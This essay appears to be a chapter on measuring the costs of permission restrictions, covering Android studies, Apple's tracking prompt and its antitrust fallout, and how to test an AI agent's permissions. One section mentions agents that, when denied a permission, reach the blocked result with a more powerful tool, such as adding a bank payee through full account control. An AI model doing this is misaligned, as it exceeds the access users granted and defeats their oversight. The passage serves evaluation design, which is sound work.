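Android users could not refuse individual permissions, so *MockDroid* (Beresford, Rice and colleagues, 2011) modified the system to give apps plausible false answers. An app that asked for contacts received an empty address book, and an app that tried to go online got no connection. Developers already had to handle both situations, since a new phone has no contacts and any phone can lose its signal.

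The researchers tried 23 popular apps by hand, with and without access to location and the internet, and all 23 kept running. Eleven, such as a solitaire game, worked mainly on the phone and lost little except advertisements and online score tables. The other 12 depended on online content and could do little without a connection. Losing location mattered less, because many apps let the user type in a place instead. The study did not count how many apps got worse, and an app can keep running without being much use, as when a weather app cannot download a forecast.

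Hornyack, Han and colleagues, in *These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For*, measured the damage more closely that same year. Their system, AppFence, could give an app false data, or let it read the real data but block any message sending it off the phone. They scripted taps to perform the main tasks of each of 50 apps, and ran each script with and without the protection. The phone took a screenshot after every command, and software highlighted the differences for the researchers to judge. They called an app "broken" if it crashed or could no longer do its main job, and "less functional" if it lost something secondary.

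| Protection applied to all 12 kinds of data | No change | Only ads missing | Less functional | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data | 28 (56%) | 0 | 14 (28%) | 8 (16%) |
| Blocked messages | 16 (32%) | 11 (22%) | 10 (20%) | 13 (26%) |

With the better method for each app, 33 of the 50 (66%) would have had no side effects. In the other 17, a feature depended on sending the data off the device, for example to search for shops near the user.

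The researchers chose apps that requested many permissions and sent sensitive data, so the restrictions would probably have done less damage to a typical app. But the scripts took only three and a half minutes on average and may have missed features that broke. Some of the damage came from poor programming. When one app failed to reach an advertising server, it treated the phone as offline and stopped all network use.

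Hornyack and colleagues then took the apps that had suffered and restricted one kind of data at a time.

| Data replaced with false data | Apps requesting it | Less functional | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Device ID | 43 | 6 | 0 |
| Location | 36 | 5 | 5 |
| Contacts | 14 | 2 | 2 |

The six apps affected by a false device ID were games that could no longer load a score profile shared with other games. False data did less damage than blocking messages when users rarely see the data, as with the device ID, but it did more damage with contacts, because people need to see their real contacts to choose one.

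Restricting an agent by giving it false data would be riskier than restricting an app that way. When an app shows an empty address book, the user can see that something is wrong. An agent given an empty mailbox might wrongly report that the user owes the plumber nothing. A clear refusal is better because the agent can pass it on to the user.

### Removing permissions outright

In *Quantifying the Effects of Removing Permissions from Android Applications*, Kennedy, Gustafson and Chen chose about 100 apps for each of seven permissions. They removed that permission from each app's manifest without supplying anything in its place, then had a program tap through the app. Of the 662 apps they tested, 39 (5.9%) crashed because of the missing permission. Removing access to contacts crashed the most apps (20 of 96), followed by precise location (13 of 99) and the calendar (6 of 91).

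Removing the camera or microphone permission crashed no apps, because Android acted as if the phone had no such hardware. But a document scanner would pass this test even though it could no longer scan anything. The study also missed crashes in parts of an app that the program never reached, and counted only crashes that produced one particular error.

*revDroid*, by Fang, Han and colleagues, looked for possible crashes in the code of 248 popular apps collected in September 2015, just before the release of Android 6.0. In 70% of the apps, at least one call that needed a permission had no code to handle a refusal.

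The 5.9% and 70% figures measure different things, and the share of apps that crashed for real users was probably somewhere between them. An app crashes only if a user refuses the permission and then reaches the part of the app that needs it. The app also has to be built for Android 6.0, because the system usually gives older apps an empty result or a default error after a refusal.

Both studies found that refusing camera access was much safer than refusing access to contacts. Developers had handled refusal in 95% of the camera calls that Fang and colleagues examined, but in none of the 73 calls for reading contacts. Google's camera guide included sample code and instructions to check for errors, which probably helped.

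An app's ability to keep working when a permission is refused is not evidence that the app is honest. Only 27% of the 132 malware samples in the same study had a call that could fail this way. Fang and colleagues suspect that malware developers wanted their apps to run on as many phones as possible.

### How developers adapted

By June 2017, many developers had adapted their apps to Android 6.0. *Droid M+* (Gasparis, Aqil and colleagues, 2018) examined 2,671 popular free apps that were built for the new system and used sensitive permissions. Of these, 376 asked for permissions as soon as the user opened them. Most of the 376 kept running after a refusal and asked again when a feature needed the access. But the developers of 80 apps had chosen to make them shut down if the user refused a permission, even though the apps' main function did not require it.

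Apps also needed extra code to support refusals. Android does not pause an app's code while the user decides, so developers often had to move the rest of a task into a separate function that runs after the user responds.

Gasparis and colleagues emailed 2,500 addresses to ask why developers had not made the change, and 99 of the 187 who replied said it was too laborious. This is weak evidence because fewer than 8% replied, the researchers suggested that reason in the survey, and nobody reported how many hours the work took. The researchers were also building a tool to make the change easier.

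Mayya and Viswanathan found that only non-essential permissions predicted a delay. Rewriting the request for an essential permission is just as much work, so effort alone does not explain the delays.

### Installs, ratings and continued use

If refusals made apps much worse, users might rate them lower or stop using them. In Mayya and Viswanathan's comparison, ratings barely changed when apps moved to Android 6.0's prompts. But the study used each app's lifetime rating, which changes slowly. If an app has 100,000 ratings averaging 4.0 stars and the next 5,000 average 3.5, its lifetime rating falls by only about 0.02. User satisfaction could therefore have changed more than the ratings did.

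Google had data that could have helped show whether restricting permissions makes apps less useful. Developers who received its warnings about unusual permissions removed a total of 51,591 permissions from their apps, and Peddinti and colleagues estimate that the removals affected more than 55 billion installations. They had install counts for these apps but did not report whether installs, ratings or continued use changed afterwards. The developers who removed permissions may also have been those whose apps lost the least without them.

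People's stated preferences don't show how much usefulness is lost to restriction either. In the 2017 study by Wijesekera and colleagues, refusing a request had no effect on the app, and the researchers note that people might refuse less often if they had to give up a feature. Participants in a later trial, in which Android made these decisions for them, reported no problems with their apps. But only a few dozen people took part, so the trial could easily have missed uncommon problems.

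### Which costs the phone studies measured

| Study | Function lost | Function degraded | Time answering prompts | Developer work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beresford and colleagues | Checked by hand | Described but not counted | No | No |
| Hornyack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Crashes only | No | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Possible crashes | No | No | Only the number of calls to fix |
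| Gasparis and colleagues | Apps that shut down | No | No | Opinions, not hours |

Only Hornyack and colleagues counted the functions that restrictions degraded. Their screenshots would not have shown a slowdown like the one scoped storage caused in the Dolphin emulator. They also deliberately left out the cost to developers of missing advertisements.

None of the five measured the time people spend on prompts. In the August 2026 study of user-written rules, participants who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each prompt, which gives a rough estimate for agents. Real prompts may cause longer delays, because an agent can sit idle until the user returns to the computer.

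### Removing an agent's permissions one at a time

Hornyack and colleagues' experiment can be adapted to an agent. For an assistant that finds and pays household bills, it could go like this:

1. Collect tasks that people really give the assistant, and define success for each, such as a bank record showing the right payee and amount.
2. Run the tasks with full access. The assistant will fail some of them even then, so this gives a baseline.
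3. Remove one permission and run the same tasks again.
4. Replace that permission with something narrower, such as letting the user pick a mail thread, and repeat.
5. Record whether the assistant finished alone, finished with the user's help or failed, and time the user's answers to prompts separately.
6. Record how many hours developers spent building each narrower version.

The numbers in this table are invented, with 100 runs for each form of access.

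| Access (invented results) | Finished alone | Finished with help | Failed | Prompt time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 90 | 4 | 6 | 8 seconds |
| Cannot read mail | 20 | 50 | 30 | 6 seconds |
| User picks the mail thread | 84 | 8 | 8 | 18 seconds |
| Cannot add payees | 82 | 11 | 7 | 8 seconds |
| Can add payees after a separate prompt | 89 | 5 | 6 | 9 seconds |
| Cannot delete mail | 90 | 4 | 6 | 8 seconds |

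Without access to mail, the assistant fails 24 more tasks and needs help with 46 more. Time spent on prompts falls only because fewer tasks get as far as a payment. Letting the user pick the mail thread avoids 22 of the 24 extra failures and adds ten seconds per task. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the user values keeping the rest of the mailbox private. Removing the right to delete mail doesn't make the assistant less useful on these tasks, though it would if they included tidying the inbox.

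Some of these differences could be due to chance, because an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. With 100 runs each, the margin of error on the drop from 90 to 82 is about 10 percentage points. The tester would need about 300 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a drop that small.

The tester should also check how the assistant finished each task. Agents sometimes switch to a more powerful tool when an ordinary one fails. If the assistant loses permission to add payees but adds one anyway with a tool that controls the whole bank account, finishing the task does not show that it can work with less access.

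Finally, the tester should remove all the seemingly unnecessary permissions at once and run the tasks again. The assistant might be able to get the invoice from either the mailbox or the plumber's website. Removing access to either one would then do no harm, but removing access to both would stop it from paying the bill.

Few of the agent results described so far come from a comparison like this. Santos-Grueiro's test of Portico comes close, because it ran the same coding tasks with and without early withdrawal of access and found no difference in success. The permission predictor built by Wu and colleagues matched users' decisions 85.1% of the time, but that figure does not measure how many tasks an agent could finish. If a flight booking needs four pieces of data and the predictor's errors are independent, it would get all four decisions right only about 52% of the time. Some of the errors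 would grant access the user did not want to give, which harms privacy but does not stop the booking.

### Anthropic's pull-request figure

Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use Claude Code's automatic mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes for others to review). The mode could plausibly cause this increase, because Claude can keep working while the user is in a meeting or asleep.

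However, Anthropic does not describe how it made the comparison, and when it published the figure, users or their employers still had to choose to turn the mode on. The most active programmers may have been the most likely to do so.

Suppose heavy users submit ten pull requests a week and light users submit six, whichever mode they use. If 75% of the people in automatic mode are heavy users, that group averages 9.0. If 30% of the people in manual mode are heavy users, that group averages 7.2. The automatic group then submits 25% more per person, even though the mode doesn't change anyone's output.

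The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure of useful work, because people might split the same work into smaller changes or submit more changes that their colleagues reject. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a blocked action, and takes this as evidence that the mode's automatic reviewer works "without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure does not show how many of those blocks were mistaken or how much time Claude lost to them.

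A company could measure the effect by randomly choosing which accounts start in automatic mode. It would then compare everyone in the two groups, including people who later switched modes, because leaving them out would reintroduce self-selection. Counting only changes that colleagues accepted and did not later undo would come closer to measuring useful work.

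## Measuring what an opt-in costs businesses: Apple's tracking prompt

When a phone user refuses to share data, businesses the user has never heard of may lose money, even if the app works as before. Economists got a good chance to measure such losses in April 2021, when Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites.

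### What the prompt changed

Every iPhone has an identifier for advertisers (IDFA), a code that lets different companies recognize the same device. Before Apple introduced its tracking prompt, apps could read the IDFA by default. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who sees an ad for a Nike shoe on Facebook, taps it and buys the shoe in Nike's app. The app reports the purchase and the phone's IDFA to Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta can then credit the sale to the ad and show the ad to other people who seem likely to buy.

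Since iOS 14.5, an app can get the IDFA, Apple's advertising identifier for the device, only if the user agrees to a prompt: "Allow [app name] to track your activity across other companies' apps and websites?" If the user chooses "Ask App Not to Track", Meta can no longer use the IDFA to connect the user's purchases with the ads they saw. Meta began estimating many of these sales instead of counting them.

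Refusing permission does not stop a company from recording what people do in its own apps. Meta can still follow a person across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google can do the same across Search, YouTube and Maps, as UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet* points out.

Before Apple introduced the prompt, apps could track iPhone users by default, but now they need the user's permission first. Android users can also block tracking, but it takes several steps, and most Android phones leave an identifier visible unless the user completes them.

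Apple also forbids apps to turn off features for people who say no to tracking, according to CPO Magazine. Someone who refuses a news app's request can still read the same articles but will see ads less closely matched to their interests.

### How many people opted in

Press reports and analytics firms cited by Aridor and colleagues suggest that 80–85% of people who saw Apple's tracking prompt refused. By comparison, Android users refused about one in six ordinary permission requests.

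Other published figures are harder to interpret. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) gives opt-in rates of 11–15% after the launch and an industry average of 38% in early 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. The article does not state whether these rates count all users or only those who saw a prompt. The 35% and 38% figures come from the same report, by the analytics company Adjust, but the much larger rise since 2021 may partly reflect a different way of counting.

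An app's opt-in rate can double if it is calculated only among users who see the prompt rather than among all users. iPhone users can turn off tracking requests for every app at once, and those who do never see a prompt. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 300 have turned off all requests, 200 have an older version of iOS that lacks the prompt, and 500 see the prompt. If 200 of those 500 tap "Allow", the opt-in rate is 40% among users who were asked but 20% among all users.

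The first figure is better for studying how people answer the prompt. Advertisers care more about how many devices they can track, and even the second figure can overstate that. Facebook and a shop's app both need permission before a shoe purchase can be matched to a Facebook ad by IDFA. If 40% of people allowed each app and their two answers were unrelated, only 16% would allow both.

### What advertisers lost

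*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) measured how much advertisers gain from data collected outside Meta's own services. Its randomized experiment covered more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram, all of whom normally had Meta show their ads to people likely to make a purchase. Meta identified those people using data on sales from the advertisers' own sites.

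The researchers withheld each ad from some users at random to find out how many people would have bought the product anyway. For a small share of the traffic, they also had Meta use its own data to choose people who were likely to click on the ad, and again withheld the ad from some of them.

The median advertiser paid $38.16 for each additional customer with the outside data and would have paid $49.93 without it, an increase of 31%. Small advertisers lost disproportionately more. In a 2023 presentation of the work, Wernerfelt and colleagues also reported that gaining a long-term customer cost 16% more without the data.

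The researchers had inside access to Meta, which benefits from evidence that tracking is valuable, but random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss. The experiment still doesn't directly measure the prompt's effect, because some users kept allowing tracking, Meta could improve its methods, and advertisers could spend their money elsewhere. Aridor and colleagues think the experiment probably overstates the effect, depending on how well Meta adapted its purchase campaigns to the loss of data.

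Aridor and colleagues first compared Meta campaigns that aimed for purchases with campaigns by the same advertisers that aimed for clicks. Only the purchase campaigns relied on outside data. After the prompt appeared, the share of people who clicked on an ad fell by 37% in the purchase campaigns relative to the click campaigns. The two had followed similar trends before April 2021, so the prompt is the likely cause.

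In their 2024 draft, Aridor and colleagues divided 1,801 online retailers into two halves by how much of their revenue came from people arriving from Facebook or Instagram, then compared how revenue changed in each half after April 2021. Revenue at the more Meta-dependent retailers fell by 39% relative to the others. In the *Management Science* version (2025), they used several methods and gave a range of 8–40%.

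These are relative declines. If one group's revenue stays flat while the other's grows by 25%, the first group ends up 20% behind even though its revenue hasn't fallen. The paper's *Online Appendix* describes a similar pattern, in which revenue kept growing at the less dependent retailers and leveled off at the more dependent ones.

The top of the range also looks high compared with other figures in the 2024 draft. The median retailer got only 1% of its revenue from people who arrived from Facebook or Instagram, and the average was 4%. Those figures leave out customers who saw an ad and later reached the retailer another way, but it would take a great many such customers to explain a 39% loss. The year before the prompt was also the first full year of the pandemic, and the reopening of physical shops may have hurt Meta-dependent retailers more than others.

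The evidence is stronger on which retailers suffered. In the draft, the decline came from the smaller half of retailers, while the larger half had no statistically significant loss. Sales records from a separate group of 222 firms help explain the difference. Firms that relied heavily on Meta received 28.5% fewer orders from new customers relative to the other firms but had no significant change in orders from repeat customers. A new shop has to find strangers who might want its product because, unlike an established one, it has no past buyers to email.

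### Meta's loss and Google's gain

In February 2022, Meta's chief financial officer told investors that Apple's changes would reduce the company's revenue that year by about $10 billion, or roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. The figure was a forecast, and Meta had a reason to blame Apple for its slowing growth.

Adding the $10 billion to the retailers' losses would not give a total cost, because money one company loses can go to another. If a retailer moves $100 of advertising from Instagram to Google, Meta loses $100 and Google gains it. In the study by Aridor and colleagues, the advertisers most dependent on Meta moved about five percentage points of their spending to Google and none to TikTok. Google can observe people on its many services without the IDFA. Some of the retailers' lost sales probably went to competitors too.

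### What happened to apps

Advertising technology companies predicted that the prompt would badly damage the market for apps, because many free apps depend on advertising. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, tested this by comparing Apple's store with Google's over the 18 months around the prompt's introduction. According to the June 2026 revision, the number of apps in Apple's store dipped and soon recovered. Developers briefly released fewer new apps but did not withdraw existing ones at a higher rate. Neither the number of reviews, used to measure engagement, nor the average rating, used to measure quality, changed meaningfully.

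Developers could have made up for lost advertising revenue by charging users. Kesler, in *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization*, compared more than 580,000 iPhone apps with apps on Google's store and found a small shift toward payments. PPC Land reports that the prompt made apps 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price, or about 7 more apps in every 10,000.

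Neither result measures how much advertising income developers lost. An app can stay in the store, free and well rated, while its developer earns much less from it. Comparing the two stores could also understate the damage, because a developer who lost income on iPhones might have cut back on the Android version as well.

### What users gained

The studies of advertisers did not put a value on privacy, so they cannot show whether the prompt did more good than harm. One possible benefit is less fraud, because criminals can use leaked or traded personal data to choose victims. Bian, Pagel and colleagues tested this in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023) by comparing American ZIP codes with different shares of iPhone users. They estimated that a 10% larger share of iPhone users led to about 3% fewer complaints of financial fraud after the prompt appeared. However, places with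 many iPhones tend to be richer, so their fraud rates may have changed for other reasons.

Some tracking continued despite refusals. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. Apple blocked the IDFA, but many apps still collected details about the device that can identify it when combined, a technique called fingerprinting. The researchers found nine apps breaking Apple's rules by using a shared identifier that an Alibaba-owned company computed on its servers.

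The button's wording, "Ask App Not to Track", is accurate because Apple's software enforces only part of the refusal, by withholding the device's advertising identifier (IDFA). The rest is a request, because apps need some details about the device to work. Apple backs that request with the threat of removal from the App Store.

### The charge that Apple favored itself

Apple also sells advertising, but for its own ads it replaces the tracking prompt with a separate one that asks about "personalized" ads. According to PPC Land, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took the preliminary view that the tracking prompt steered people toward refusing while Apple's own prompt steered them toward agreeing. The tracking prompt had a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", for example, and gave developers little room to explain the benefits of sharing data.

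European developers also had to show a second prompt of their own. France's competition authority explains in *Targeted advertising* that a "yes" to Apple's prompt does not count as valid consent under French privacy law. Users had to accept both prompts to allow tracking, so one refusal was enough to stop it. If 60% of people accepted each prompt and their two answers were unrelated, only 36% would accept both. Apple asked only once for its own advertising. Before iOS 15 it did not ask at all, and France's privacy regulator fined it for that.

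Apple may also have had a financial motive. It often takes a commission when users pay for an app but generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue, so it gains if developers switch from ads to payments. Kesler's results suggest it gained little from such switches.

Apple replies that its own advertising does not need the tracking prompt because it doesn't use the IDFA or combine data from different companies. The Bundeskartellamt accepted that description but noted that Apple can use data from its own services, which small developers cannot match. *Apple Faces Polish Antitrust Probe Over App Tracking Transparency* (MacRumors, 2025) quotes a statement in which Apple blamed the "data tracking industry" for the complaints and said pressure could force it to withdraw the feature in Europe.

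Four national authorities have now acted.

| Country | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France | March 2025 | Fine of €150 million for the way Apple ran the prompt between April 2021 and July 2023 |
| Italy | December 2025 | Fine of €98.6 million for making developers ask twice |
| Germany | August 2026 | Binding commitments to redesign the prompt, with no fine and no finding that Apple broke the law |
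| Poland | October 2026 | Binding commitments to use neutral, clearer prompts |

None of them objected to asking users for permission. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) wrote that Apple could have protected privacy equally well by letting developers get consent in a single step. The French authority's *Decision 25-D-02* quotes the French privacy regulator's opinion that a "marginal improvement" to the prompt would have let developers get consent with one question, while keeping refusal as easy as consent.

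The French decision did not order specific changes, and the associations that had complained said Apple had made none. In January 2026, a Paris court refused to suspend the prompt (MLex, *Apple avoids temporary French suspension of App Tracking Transparency system*, 2026). Apple's appeal against the fine was still undecided in April.

### Rewriting the question

The German commitments are much more detailed. Apple will remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the tracking prompt, and make its wording and button order more like those in the prompt for Apple's own services. Developers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, instead of a sentence or two. They can also combine the tracking prompt with the one that privacy law requires, if the result meets all the legal requirements.

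Apple has four months from receiving the decision, dated August 13, so the new prompt is due around mid-December 2026. The commitments last seven years, and an independent trustee will monitor them. In Poland, Apple has two months from when the decision becomes final, and must appoint a liaison officer to handle developers' complaints, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026).

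The advertising industry welcomed the German decision. ZAW (2026), the German advertising association, called it a "substantial basis" for damages claims by companies that had lost money. Claimants may still have to prove that Apple broke the law, because the case ended without such a finding.

Users may find the new prompt harder to deal with. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects longer and more complicated requests. A text of 4,000 characters runs to more than 600 words. In the permission experiments by Elbitar and colleagues, people often couldn't recall even a short reason they had just seen, though those reasons still made them more likely to agree. The head of the Bundeskartellamt said the aim was a free and informed choice, not a higher opt-in rate.

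The redesign will be a useful test of whether the prompt's design affects opt-in rates, because the commitments apply only to users in Germany. If rates rise there but not in Austria, some of the earlier refusals were probably due to the design of Apple's prompt rather than a firm objection to tracking. The comparison could not separate the effects of the symbol, the wording and the developers' explanations, which will all change together.

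### When refusing an agent is free

Apple's prompt shows that many people refuse when they lose nothing by it, and that the cost of their refusal can fall on businesses outside the transaction. Only some of an AI agent's requests are like this. For example, the assistant that pays the plumber might ask to use the user's mail in three ways.

| Request | What refusal costs the user | Who else may lose |
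|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for the invoice | The user has to find it, or the assistant can't pay it | The company, if the user gives up on the product |
| Remember the plumber's details for next time | The user has to repeat them | Hardly anyone |
| Use the invoice to choose ads | Nothing | The company and its advertisers |

Opt-in rates for tracking are a reasonable guide only to the third request. They would badly underestimate how many people grant the first, because someone who refuses it loses the service they wanted. A high approval rate for mail access would not show that users were comfortable with it, since some may have disliked the request but accepted it because the assistant was little use otherwise.

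A company could hide its request to use data for advertising inside its request to read mail to pay bills. A single OAuth scope for reading mail gives the assistant the invoice without limiting what the company does with it afterwards. Users who would have refused advertising if asked separately would then accept it to get their bills paid. An agent platform could prevent this with a rule like Apple's that requires companies to ask separately about any use the task doesn't need and forbids them from withholding the service from people who refuse.

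Such a rule would be harder to enforce than the block on the IDFA. Apple can withhold the identifier from an app, but the assistant needs the invoice to do its job. The mail provider cannot see what happens to the text once it reaches the company's servers. As with fingerprinting, the platform would have to rely on audits and penalties.

Double prompts could also return with agents. A phone maker's own assistant might need the user to approve one prompt before it can read mail, while a rival might need approval for two, one from the phone and one from the mail provider. Refusing either prompt would stop the rival from reading mail.
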